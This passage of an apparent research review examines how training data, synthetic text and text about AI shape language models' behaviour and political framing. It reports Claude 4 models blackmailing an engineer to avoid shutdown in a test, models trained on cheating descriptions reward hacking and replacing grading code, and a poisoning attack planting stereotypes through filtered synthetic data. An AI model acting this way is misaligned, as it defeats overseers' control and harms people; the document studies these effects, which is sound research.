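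An earlier study by Hadad and colleagues, which Vlahos and colleagues summarise, compared framing in the introductions of 395 pairs of articles. Framing was similar in the two encyclopedias except on American politics, where Grokipedia's introductions contained more praise and put less emphasis on conflict. This fits another of Koch and Posztos's results, an average shift of only 0.002 across 98,013 biographies of all kinds of people.

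*User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such differences affect a model. The researchers fine-tuned two copies each of two Qwen3 models, one copy on the Wikipedia versions of 52,304 political articles and the other on the Grokipedia versions of the same articles. They used LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the model's original parameters unchanged.

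Each copy then debated 62 political propositions with simulated users. Users of every political orientation argued both for and against each proposition. For example, a left-wing user might oppose a tax increase because it burdens workers, and a right-wing user because it extends the power of the state. The researchers recorded how often the model accepted the user's argument by the end of the debate. The table shows the acceptance rate for left-wing users minus the rate for right-wing users, in percentage points, after statistical adjustment.

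| | Original model | Trained on Wikipedia | Trained on Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +16.2 | +13.1 | −1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | +14.3 | +8.6 | +0.1 |

Training on Grokipedia removed the preference for left-wing users' arguments but didn't clearly create the opposite preference, since neither figure in the last column differs significantly from zero. A gap can also close because a model accepts fewer arguments from everyone, but that is unlikely to explain the whole result for the smaller model, which became more receptive to radical-right users relative to left-wing ones.

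This is the best evidence so far that a model can pick up the slant of an AI-written source, since both copies had the same base model, training method and topics. It also comes closer than most studies to measuring frames, because the users could share a position and differ only in their reasons for it. But it measured which reasons a model accepts from someone else, not which ones it gives unprompted. As in the earlier experiment with partisan news, the articles (about 165 to 172 million tokens) came at the end of training and weren't mixed with other text.

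### Traits in text about something else

AI-written text can also pass on a trait that it never mentions to a model trained on it. Cloud, Le and colleagues named this subliminal learning in 2025. In their best-known experiment, they told a model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. After removing any output that referred to the trait, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the numbers. The copy then chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than it had before fine-tuning.

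This probably happens because each parameter of a model affects many outputs. The instruction to love owls slightly changes which numbers the teacher writes. When the student's parameters change to reproduce those numbers, the same changes also make "owl" more likely. A student with different starting parameters would need different changes to reproduce the numbers, and those changes would have no particular reason to affect owls. Cloud and colleagues gave a mathematical argument for the case where teacher and student share their starting parameters, and found no such transfer between independently trained models.

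Later studies found that a shared starting model isn't necessary but makes a large difference. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model told to love cats wrote a million number sequences. After training on these sequences, a student that started from the same Qwen model named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, while a Llama student did so in a few percent.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested many pairs of small base models. In the runs where the student exceeded every comparison model, the median rise in the probability of the teacher's favourite animal was 35 points when teacher and student were the same model, 6 points when they had the same starting parameters but received their pretraining data in a different order, and 0.8 points when both the parameters and the order differed. Distillation on the teacher's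 probabilities worked more consistently, passing on a preference in 26 of 30 pairs of different models.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that it depends on training only a small add-on, as Cloud and colleagues did with their open-weight models. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained all of a model's parameters. It also depended on the hidden instructions that precede a conversation. One student mentioned wolves in 9% of its answers before training. After training, it did so in 50% when the instructions were the same as in training and in 13% when they were absent. Tang and colleagues did get the effect while training all the parameters, though in a model about a fortieth of the size. Pretraining changes every parameter, so the dispute affects whether we should expect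 the effect to be possible in pretraining.

In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) ran the experiment most similar to the rewriting of web pages. They told GPT-4.1 nano to love a certain animal and had it paraphrase sentences on unrelated subjects, such as microscopes. Filters removed paraphrases that changed the meaning or contained related words. When the animal was the dolphin, a copy of the model trained on the remaining paraphrases chose dolphins 19 percentage points more often than a copy trained on neutral paraphrases. The increase was 18 points even when the sentences insulted dolphins. But the effect was strong for only two of the five animals, and the same model wrote the paraphrases and was trained on them.

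*Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, August 2026) applied the idea to social stereotypes. The researchers weakened a teacher model's safety training by fine-tuning it on reckless advice about extreme sports. They then presented it with a stereotype as fact, such as that Muslims are dangerous, and had it write stories and computer code. Filters removed everything that mentioned the group, even indirectly. The researchers fine-tuned ordinary models on the rest and asked them questions such as who had probably planted a bomb, to which the only correct answer was that nobody could know.

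Bias scores, which can reach 100, rose by 16 to 25 points on average after training on the stories and by 3 to 16 points after training on the code. These figures use whichever stage of training gave the largest rise, so they somewhat overstate the method's effect. Mathematical text had no meaningful effect. Training on another model family's stories and code usually raised scores less. Mistral's scores rose by 7 points on average instead of 19, and OLMo's fell by 3 points instead of rising by 14.

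The attack also required deliberate preparation. When the teacher still had its normal safety training, its stories and code made the students less biased. This is somewhat reassuring about ordinary synthetic data. So is the result for mathematics, which is a large part of what developers distil from stronger models.

All these experiments fine-tuned the student only on the teacher's output, and none mixed such text into a pretraining corpus. The closest evidence comes from Tang and colleagues, who took students from different points in pretraining and trained them on a teacher's probabilities. A student taken after 2,000 of 143,000 steps acquired almost nothing from teachers that influenced later students. AI text near the end of pretraining may therefore pass on more than the same text at the start. A new model also starts from random parameters that it doesn't share with the model that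 wrote the text, which should weaken the effect further. These studies tested preferences and stereotypes, and it is unknown whether a frame for a political dispute can spread this way.

### Narrowing from one model to the next

A generator doesn't need a slant of its own to change the balance of frames. It only has to exaggerate the existing one. Suppose that people use frame A in 60% of their text about a dispute, and that a model turns a share p in its corpus into

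p² / (p² + (1 − p)²)

in its own text. A temperature of 0.5 has exactly this effect on a choice between two tokens. The first model then uses frame A 69% of the time. If the next corpus is half human text and half text from this model, frame A's share of it is 65%, the average of 60% and 69%. The table continues the calculation and adds two other cases. In one, the developer keeps the original human text and adds an equal amount of new model text each time. In the other, each corpus consists only of the previous model's text.

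| Corpus | Half new human text each time | Original human text plus all model text so far | Model text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 1st new corpus | 65% | 65% | 69% |
| 2nd | 68% | 69% | 84% |
| 3rd | 71% | 72% | 96% |
| 5th | 74% | 78% | almost 100% |
| 10th | 75% | 86% | almost 100% |

If half of each corpus is new human text, frame A's share of the corpus settles at 75%, the average of 60% in the human text and 90% in the model's text. Readers would still see frame A far more often in the model's answers than in human writing.

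The last column resembles model collapse, which Shumailov and colleagues described in 2024. They trained successive models on the output of earlier ones and found that rare content disappeared first, until the output became narrow and repetitive. Rare content can disappear even without sharpening. If one article in a thousand uses a certain frame, a random sample of a thousand articles has a 37% chance of containing no example of it, and a model trained only on such a sample can't learn the frame.

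Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in the same year that developers don't normally throw away their old data. When the researchers added each model's output to the original human text instead of replacing that text, errors stayed within a limit and the models did not collapse. Keeping the old data works well against random loss, because the rare articles remain in the corpus, but it does less to prevent sharpening. In the middle column, all the human text stays in the corpus but makes up a shrinking part of it, and frame A's share keeps rising. To stop the rise, developers have to preserve the proportion of human text as well as the text itself.

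Developers have a practical reason to do that. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) found that models performed best on a mixture, with about 12.5% synthetic text for a 3-billion-parameter model and 25% for a 6-billion-parameter model. Visokay and colleagues found that roughly a quarter of web pages contain some model text. If a quarter of every corpus were model text, frame A would settle at 64%, close to its 60% share among people. Results with real corpora could be better or worse, since a rewritten page keeps part of its author's frame, and developers can sample at higher temperatures or use several generators.

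Stored human text also can't cover events that happened after people wrote it. For a dispute that begins in 2027, the balance of frames will depend on new pages, and AI writes a growing share of those.

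## Do models learn how to behave from text about AI?

A pretraining corpus contains a lot of text about AI, such as news reports, safety research and novels in which computers turn on their makers. Developers usually tell a finished model that it is an AI assistant. If text about AI shapes how the model behaves in that role, a corpus with many descriptions of treacherous AI could make it behave worse. Researchers call this hypothesis self-fulfilling misalignment, where misalignment means acting against what developers or users want, for example by deceiving them.

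The experiments on this question measure models' choices and actions, not their stance or framing. They are still relevant to default frames because a corpus's usual description of how AI systems behave is a frame, and a model may apply it to itself.

### From description to behaviour

The best-known early statement of this hypothesis is *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025), by Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Turner argued that when a capable model is trained on an essay warning that capable AI is likely to have harmful goals, it becomes more likely to take on such goals itself. Some readers objected that a capable AI would discover deception anyway. Turner replied that the concern is whether training on the claim that AI deceives makes a model deceive, not whether the model knows about deception. Turner asked people to change how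 they train AI, not to stop discussing its risks, since self-censorship would have little effect on a dataset of trillions of tokens. According to Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, Turner considers the hypothesis still "pretty hypothetical".

Learning how to behave from text about AI depends on learning from descriptions as well as examples. Suppose a corpus contains articles saying that an assistant called Marlow always answers in rhyme, but no conversations with Marlow. If a developer tells a model trained on this corpus that it is Marlow and it starts to rhyme, it has turned a description into behaviour. Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning, because the relevant fact is in the training data and not in the prompt. In the source formula, the words "you are an AI assistant" give more weight to text about AI assistants.

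### Corpora that differ only in what they say about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran the first controlled test of the hypothesis in pretraining. They compared four main models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. One was trained on the ordinary text, and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, which showed AI systems acting badly for one model and well for the other.

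The team removed discussion of AI with a blocklist that caught any page containing a term like "OpenAI", "large language models" or "Skynet", the hostile computer network in the *Terminator* films. It also caught pages that mentioned something like a robot along with a negative word like "dangerous". The blocklist removed 9.3% of the pretraining data, which the team replaced with repeats of other pages. The list was deliberately broad, so it also removed some ordinary writing, including text about science and software. One page it caught was a podcast transcript that mostly advertised a course on professional networking.

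To test the models, the team had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions based on texts about AI safety. Each describes a situation and offers two actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it pursue the developers' goals or secretly pursue the AI's own.

Other models wrote the synthetic documents for 2,671 of the questions, about 2,800 of each kind per question. The documents included news articles, research papers and film plots, and showed an AI in a similar situation choosing one action and explaining why it avoided the other. The remaining 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no matching documents.

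The table shows how often each model chose the bad action when the prompt described it as an AI. It includes four more models that received the synthetic documents only late in training.

| Text about AI | Base model, matched questions | Base model, held-out questions | After post-training, matched | After post-training, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 41% | 39% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% | 31% | 26% |
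| Bad examples throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
| Bad examples in midtraining only | 67% | 60% | 47% | 41% |
| Bad examples after midtraining | 74% | 68% | 48% | 43% |
| Good examples throughout | 9% | 6% | 12% | 10% |
| Good examples in midtraining only | 6% | 4% | 20% | 20% |
| Good examples after midtraining | 1% | 1% | 14% | 14% |

Good examples had a much larger effect than removing text about AI. Bad examples spread throughout training raised the rate slightly on matched questions but not on held-out ones.

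With two options, presented in both orders, random guessing would produce a rate of 50%. The ordinary model's rate was close to that, at 45%, and it was also the most inclined to pick an option because of its position. It may have scored 45% partly because it often couldn't tell which action to choose, so the result is weak evidence that ordinary web text gives a model bad intentions. The rates of 74% and 68% after late bad examples are well above chance and show that a model can learn to make the bad choice from such documents.

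Adding synthetic text late in training was also efficient. The models in the "after midtraining" rows received one billion extra tokens, half of them synthetic. This was less than a tenth of the synthetic text that the other models received throughout training, yet the late-trained base models changed more. After post-training, the models given good examples throughout did best, but those given them late came close. A developer could therefore get most of the benefit without repeating pretraining.

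The models with good examples scored two to four percentage points lower on average across seven tests of ability. The model with bad examples throughout lost about three points, so the loss may have little to do with what the documents said about AI. Tice and colleagues trained only one model on each mix, so they couldn't measure how much scores vary by chance between runs.

### The odd result after post-training

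All the models in the table received the same post-training, which followed Olmo 3's but left out reinforcement learning. When the prompt also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with good examples throughout chose badly on 9% of matched questions, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The differences between models also lasted through a further 728 million tokens of training on multiple-choice questions and Python code.

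Surprisingly, the model with bad examples throughout ended up choosing badly less often than the ordinary model, at 27% against 41%. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model trained on a lot of bad behaviour early on may represent it more distinctly, so that post-training can suppress it more easily. Earlier research found something similar with toxic text. This explanation would have to be limited to early documents, because the models given them late ended up worse than the ordinary one.

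It also doesn't explain why the model's rate of bad choices had already dropped sharply near the start of midtraining, before any post-training, even though the proportion of bad examples stayed the same. The team found no explanation for this drop. The pattern could also come from a difference between single training runs. Whatever the cause, the result contradicts the simplest version of the hypothesis, that more text about bad AI always produces a worse assistant.

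### A disposition or an answer pattern?

The good examples could have had their large effect by changing how the model is inclined to act, or by teaching it to pick a certain kind of answer. The second explanation is a serious possibility because the team had documents written for the same questions it used as a test. A model that had read 2,800 accounts of an AI telling its developers about a security flaw would probably choose "report the vulnerability" when that option appeared.

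Tice and colleagues included the held-out questions to check for this, and the effect on those questions was nearly as large. But the same model wrote both sets, on similar risks and in the same format. In many questions in both sets, the good option has the AI tell people what it knows or accept their decisions. The tested model could pass both sets with a general rule like "the AI in these stories defers to its overseers". That rule might also improve real behaviour, but the test can't show whether it does.

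Some of the team's other results suggest that the effect is fairly narrow. On a personality questionnaire, traits such as openness and agreeableness hardly differed between the models. The good examples lowered the base model's scores for manipulativeness and psychopathy, but post-training removed most of these differences. The team also tried fiction, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion, but it worked much less well than the targeted documents. They acknowledge that this may be mainly because the targeted documents were similar to the test. Another possible reason is that a novel is mostly plot and scenery, with few statements about how an AI should act.

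The team also fine-tuned the four main models on harmful medical, financial or sports advice. This kind of training can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. It happened to all four models, including the one with good examples. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, one such model recommended absolute censorship.

To defend the test, Tice and colleagues gave it to GPT-5.2, a much more capable model. It chose the bad action less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful and harmless, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. Models also did much worse on the test after being fine-tuned on harmful advice. So the questions have recognisably good and bad answers, and scores respond to at least one kind of real change in behaviour. But a model can recognise the right answer on the test and still act differently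 elsewhere. Tice and colleagues accept that their questions are simplistic, and say that models the size of theirs can't carry out the long tasks with tools that a realistic test would need.

One comparison in the paper makes the benefit look more modest. The 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, which had more extensive training but never saw these documents, chose badly on 14% of matched questions and 10% of held-out ones, about the same as the best models in the table. The documents greatly improved models that started out weak, but they may add less to a model that has already been trained thoroughly.

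### The same documents in a larger model

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, used some of the same documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model. One copy trained on 340 million tokens of good examples, another on 340 million tokens of bad ones, and a third on neither. All three then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

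On Tice and colleagues' questions, the three copies ranked in the expected order, though all did well and the differences were smaller. That order did not hold on tests less like the documents. In five of seven tests based on conversations, the copy trained on good examples and the copy trained on bad examples did about equally well. The good examples helped more in a blackmail scenario, and the bad examples in a test of concern for human wellbeing. In tasks where the model acted with some independence, such as coding problems that it could pass only by cheating, the three copies did not differ significantly on average.

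Models trained on either set of documents did at least as well in every conversation test as models trained on neither. OpenAI suggests that training on documents about AI misbehaviour may make the issue more salient to a model, whether the AI in them behaves well or badly. This would also fit the odd result with bad examples. If OpenAI is right, covering the subject at all matters more in some settings than how the documents portray AI, the opposite of what the self-fulfilling hypothesis predicts. OpenAI cautions that it tried only one kind of document and that 340 million tokens may have been too few.

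### Documents that describe cheating

An earlier experiment at Anthropic is a cleaner test of learning from descriptions. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), Hu, Wright and colleagues had a model write two sets of documents about Claude, Anthropic's assistant. One set described Claude as prone to reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. The other said that Claude never does this. The documents discussed the behaviour without showing examples of it.

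The team continued pretraining several models on one set of documents or the other, then gave them open-ended tasks that tempted them to cheat. For instance, a request for a positive phone review tested whether the model would exaggerate the phone's features. In the largest model, the rate of reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1% after the first set and fell to 3.5% after the second. In Haiku, a smaller model, it rose from 4.1% to 7.2% after the first set and fell to 2.9% after the second. In each of two other models, one of the sets had no effect.

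These tasks have no answer options to recognise, so the result is better evidence of changed behaviour than a multiple-choice score, even though the change was much smaller. However, another model judged the answers for cheating, and its judgments were imprecise because some of its criteria, such as whether an answer used "pretentious language", could apply to honest work. Serious cheating remained very rare. When a model could replace the code that graded its program, the version trained on descriptions of cheating tried to do so in 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.02% for a model trained on neither set.

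Realistic post-training removed the increase in this behaviour and nearly all of the increase in deception, but only weakened some milder effects. In another experiment, supervised training first reduced reward-seeking to very low levels in all the models. The team then trained them in a setting that rewarded cheating, and those that had been trained on the descriptions of cheating became substantially more focused on reward than the others. The documents had apparently affected what the models learned later, even though the models' behaviour had looked normal in between.

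Hu and colleagues trained three times on between 92 and 150 million tokens about one habit of one assistant. This is much more concentrated than anything a web crawl would normally contain, so the study shows that descriptions can change behaviour but leaves open whether existing descriptions have done so.

### Why Claude resorted to blackmail

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to a failure in Anthropic's own models. In a fictional test, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The team concluded that this came mostly from a gap in post-training, rather than from post-training accidentally rewarding such behaviour. Almost all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary conversations, whereas in the test the model acted on its own with tools. Kutasov and colleagues think the model treated the scenario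 as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as the stories in its pretraining data would.

Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in a related test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The result fits the idea that post-training had improved the Claude character more than the model's general expectations about AI. It doesn't show where those expectations came from. Kutasov and colleagues think science fiction is the most likely source, but they did not train a model without it.

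To remedy this, they trained base models on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and act) and on stories about AI characters who behave well. Training on a large set of both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In another comparison, adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents reduced bad behaviour by a factor of between 1.3 and 3. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many showed an AI handling a difficult conversation.

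This is the best evidence that text about AI can change more than a model's pattern of answers, because the test was unlike the documents and required the model to act. In a smaller model, the improvement also lasted through reinforcement learning. Although the experiment shows that good stories can help, it doesn't prove that bad stories caused the problem.

This also conflicts with the finding by Tice and colleagues that their stories had little effect. Anthropic's models were larger, and many of its stories described the AI character's reasoning and emotions as well as its actions. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't know which features of the stories matter.

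Training on conversations was more efficient than training on documents. Just 3 million tokens of conversations in which Claude advised a user facing an ethical dilemma nearly eliminated bad behaviour on three tests. About 30 million tokens showing an AI refusing temptations very similar to those in the tests lowered the rate of bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the responses also explained the AI's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%.

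The forecasters at AI Futures Project argue in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* that pretraining has only a minor influence on alignment. They point out that Claude 4 mostly behaves like the helpful assistant its developers trained it to be, not like the Terminator. This observation is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' explanation. If a model falls back on its pretraining data only in situations that post-training didn't cover, it will behave well in ordinary use but may still behave badly in unfamiliar situations.

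### What a model says and what it does

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock et al., 2026) examined this fallback in an invented world where AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages. One model was trained on documents about clerks who follow a charter that ranks crews by rules such as who has had the least work. Another was trained on documents about clerks who maximise profit. Both were then trained on the same 8,192 worked examples, in which following the charter and maximising profit always meant choosing the same crew.

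When the two motives later conflicted, the first model followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose profit 92% of the time. The documents had determined which motive each model learned from the same examples. But replacing just 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favoured the opposite motive cut the first model's rate to 13% and the second's to 46%. In conversation, the first model still recited and endorsed the charter about as often as before.

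Many of the charter documents also showed AI clerks applying the rules. To find out how much these demonstrations mattered, the team tested two rules that appeared in the documents but not in the later examples. The documents raised compliance with these rules from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a smaller one. The gains shrank when the team replaced the demonstrations of these rules with general descriptions. This may help explain why Tice and colleagues' documents, which show an AI making specific choices, worked so well on questions about similar choices.

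*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found another gap between what a model says and what it does. The researchers trained a model on documents saying that reward hacking is compatible with being well aligned, hoping this would stop it from misbehaving more generally once it learned to cheat. The model stated this belief and kept to it under hostile questioning, but the documents did not prevent the wider misbehaviour. Training prompts that described cheating as acceptable largely prevented it.

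### What developers do now

Anthropic has used the methods in *Teaching Claude Why* for every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, combining documents about the constitution with example conversations and varied reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues say that the methods' effects add up and that documents alone aren't enough. At OpenAI, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) took a different approach in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, using reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios to strengthen beneficial traits. They report improvements on dozens of benchmarks, including some in areas the training didn't cover.

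The case for removing text about AI from the corpus is weaker. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, removal did less than adding good examples, and combining the two brought little further benefit after post-training. A model without information about how AI can fail would also be less useful for research on preventing those failures, a drawback their questions didn't measure.

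## How much of this survives post-training?

Most people use a model only after post-training, so a frame from the corpus affects them only if it survives that stage. The experiments described so far had mixed results. In Tice and colleagues' models, the effect of good examples was still large after identical post-training (9% bad choices against 34%). In Graf and colleagues' models, instruction tuning removed most of a planted preference.

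There are three main positions. One is that post-training sets the defaults, because it comes last and is when developers decide how an assistant should answer. Another is that pretraining sets them, and post-training only reveals them by teaching the model to answer questions. The third is that each stage sets different defaults. For example, post-training might determine whether a model takes sides on abortion, while the pretraining data determines how it describes a border dispute that no trainer thought about.

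Two comparisons can help to tell these positions apart.

| | Same base model, different post-training | Different base models, same post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Post-training sets the defaults | Defaults differ | Defaults match |
| Pretraining sets the defaults | Defaults match | Defaults differ |
| Each stage sets different things | Depends on the topic | Depends on the topic |

Base models from different developers usually differ in design and size as well as in their corpora, so the comparison in the last column is most informative when only the corpus changes.

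### Neutral or incoherent?

Early evidence seemed to favour post-training. In *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) gave 11 political questionnaires, which measure stance, to 24 assistants, ten times each. Most of the questionnaires placed most of the assistants left of centre, while five base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families scored close to the centre.

However, the base models' scores were mostly indistinguishable from those of random answers. On average, 42% of their replies were invalid, often because they matched none of the allowed options, compared with 11% for the assistants. When Rozado labelled samples of replies by hand, his labels agreed with the automatic ones 56% of the time for the base models and 93% of the time for the assistants.

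A base model that often answers at random can look neutral even if it has a political preference. Suppose a model responds to what the question says only 20% of the time and otherwise picks at random between two options. When it does respond to the question, it chooses the left-leaning option 80% of the time. Overall, it chooses that option 56% of the time, which looks nearly neutral. If post-training teaches it to respond to the question 90% of the time and changes nothing else, that figure rises to 77%. The questionnaire results would move to the left even though the model's underlying preference had not changed.

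Rozado acknowledged that the lean might come from pretraining and called the base-model result inconclusive. Ceron and colleagues, who gave less weight to inconsistent answers, later found that most of the base models they tested leaned weakly the same way as their corpora. The post-training data they examined leaned further left than the web text, so both stages push in the same direction. We therefore can't tell from an assistant's lean alone which stage caused it.

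Rozado also fine-tuned copies of GPT-3.5 on about 7 million tokens of left-leaning or right-leaning text, and each copy moved to the intended side. So fine-tuning can set a model's political stance, but developers don't usually choose post-training data for its politics.

### Different base models, same post-training

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) finetuned each of two base models, the early OLMo-7B and Google's T5-11B, on each of two sets of example answers. They repeated each finetuning run with three random seeds and measured 32 cognitive biases in the resulting models. One was the framing effect, which Kahneman and Tversky's disease experiment showed in people. A model's score for this bias measures how it reacts to a frame in the prompt, not which frame it uses by default.

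Models built on the same base had more similar biases than models fine-tuned on the same data. The comparison used a silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when groups are more distinct. The score was 0.104 for models grouped by base, 0.028 for models grouped by fine-tuning data, and 0.014 for random groups. All three scores are low, so the base model was far from a complete guide to a model's biases.

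One result from this study is directly relevant to Rozado's base models. It concerns belief bias, the tendency to let a conclusion's believability influence whether the argument for it is judged logically valid. On valid arguments, the two base models scored 0.04 and −0.03, where zero means no bias. After their usual fine-tuning, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. When each was fine-tuned on the other's data instead, most copies still leaned the same way as other copies of the same base model. The base models evidently had different tendencies that fine-tuning brought out, even though they had looked equally unbiased.

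OLMo and T5 have different designs, so Itzhak and colleagues can't attribute these differences to the corpora alone. Their main experiment also used LoRA, which might preserve more of the base model's behaviour. But they found the same grouping by base model in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral whose developers had fine-tuned all the parameters.

Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the corpus better in *The Magic Correlations*. They trained models of the same design on nine mixtures of web pages, code and reference text, then gave them all the same fine-tuning. For each of 20 benchmarks, they checked whether the mixtures that did best before fine-tuning also did best afterwards. For models with a billion parameters, the average correlation was 0.59, and on two language tests it was below 0.3. Identical fine-tuning therefore changed how the mixtures ranked but did not erase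 the differences between them. The study measured accuracy and confidence, not stance or framing.

Preference training can also bring in a base model's leanings through the reward model, which is often used to score answers in place of human judges. Developers usually build the reward model from a language model too. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied ten leading reward models based on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as a reply to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

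Earlier work had compared two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to forms of "Love" and the Llama-based model to "Freedom". Across all ten models, the Llama-based ones ranked words about individual achievement higher, and the Gemma-based ones ranked words about relationships higher. The pretrained Gemma and Llama models already showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave to these words. The difference persisted when Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on identical data.

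A reward model meant to represent human judgement can also pass on preferences from its own pretraining. But the evidence comes from one-word answers, which are very different from frames. Google and Meta also don't publish their models' pretraining corpora, so outside researchers can't tell which text is responsible.

### Same base model, different post-training

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models on two popular sets of example answers. As training went on, they asked each model 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether to stop immigration. GPT-4o labelled each answer's stance as support, neutral or oppose.

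One of the sets, WildChat, consists of real users' conversations with ChatGPT, and 72% of its relevant examples are neutral. The other, Alpaca, is synthetic, and 67% of its relevant examples are supportive. Both are mainly used to teach models to follow instructions, not to give them political views, but the models quickly picked up each set's tendency. On immigration, WildChat raised the smaller Llama model's share of neutral answers by 38 percentage points within the first tenth of training. Alpaca hardly changed that share but raised the share of supportive answers by 15 points.

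Standard preference data usually had less effect. The two answers in a pair mostly took similar stances and differed in style, for example in length or tone. A formula that Christian and colleagues use shows why this matters. Ideally, preference training turns an answer's old probability into

p_new = p_old × exp(β × reward) / Z

where β sets how strongly the reward can change the model, and Z makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a model uses frame A in 70% of its answers and frame B in 30%. If the reward doesn't depend on the frame, A stays at 70%, however much the answers improve in other ways. If β is 1 and answers with frame B earn one point more, A falls to 46%. Preference training therefore leaves a default frame alone unless the judges' choices favour another frame, directly or through something that goes with it.

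When Bhatia and colleagues created pairs of answers with opposite stances, DPO, a common preference-training method, shifted the models' stances. It worked best when the model already tended to take the preferred stance. They conclude that ordinary preference data causes "minimal to no" change, but this is a little too strong, because support on climate questions rose by 27 points in one of their own runs.

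Other studies also find that both kinds of post-training can matter. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels report that values related to safety rose during supervised fine-tuning of Olmo 3 and fell during preference training. *Where do LLM values come from* used nearly 44,000 questions that each set two values against each other, and found that an Olmo model changed most during the same two stages.

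Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* describes giving pretrained Gemini models only supervised fine-tuning. These models behaved much like the released ones on tests of safety, cheating and ethical dilemmas. This suggests that the training stages after supervised fine-tuning have little effect on these behaviours in Gemini, but it doesn't show how much of the behaviour comes from pretraining and how much from supervised fine-tuning.

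### Political defaults from coding examples

WildChat and Alpaca both contain answers on the subjects that Bhatia and colleagues tested. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee instead fine-tuned the midtrained Olmo 3 7B on coding problems alone. The resulting model still leaned liberal, presented both sides of an issue, and tended to give answers friendly to China's government.

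They also tried to find the examples responsible for each habit in a broader fine-tuning set. Removing the 10% or 25% that seemed most responsible and retraining generally worked no better than removing the same number at random, with the clear exception of refusing harmful requests. Adding the examples that seemed responsible for refusals to a training set of coding problems increased refusals, which the coding problems alone didn't do. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* reports similar difficulty with unwanted traits in Gemini, including blackmail in a contrived test.

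Rosser and Lee suspect that the midtrained model already had most of these habits, and that fine-tuning made them visible by making the model act consistently as an assistant. Only 14.5% of its answers were usable as an assistant's before fine-tuning, compared with 49% afterwards. Among usable answers alone, the midtrained and fine-tuned models behaved more alike, and for some habits the difference disappeared. This resembles the earlier invented example, where a model's preference stayed the same but became easier to measure.

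The experiment has important limits. Olmo 3's midtraining data already included instructions and worked reasoning, so some of these habits may come from assistant-style text rather than ordinary web pages. When Rosser and Lee started from the model before midtraining instead, they found a larger difference between the version trained only on coding and the one trained on the full range of examples. They also used LoRA and only 1% of the usual fine-tuning data. They acknowledge that a weak signal spread across all the coding answers could have taught the model these habits.

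### Does further training bring old defaults back?

Even when post-training changes a default, the change may be fragile. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "elasticity" for a model's tendency to return to its pretraining behaviour, and explains it with an argument about data compression. A program can use a model's predictions to compress text, and a passage with probability p then takes about −log₂ p bits. For example, a passage with a probability of 1/8 takes three bits, and one with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit.

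A model of limited size can't compress everything equally well. Training reduces the total number of bits needed to encode the data, and most of that total comes from the largest dataset. If the pretraining corpus is 10,000 times as large as the alignment data, then under Ji and colleagues' theorem, adding a small third dataset worsens the model's fit to the alignment data roughly 10,000 times as fast as its fit to the corpus. They compare the datasets to springs joined end to end, with the smaller dataset as the weaker spring, which stretches more.

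The theorem assumes the model compresses all three datasets together. In practice, developers train on them one after another, and later text has more influence, so the ratio isn't a forecast for a real model.

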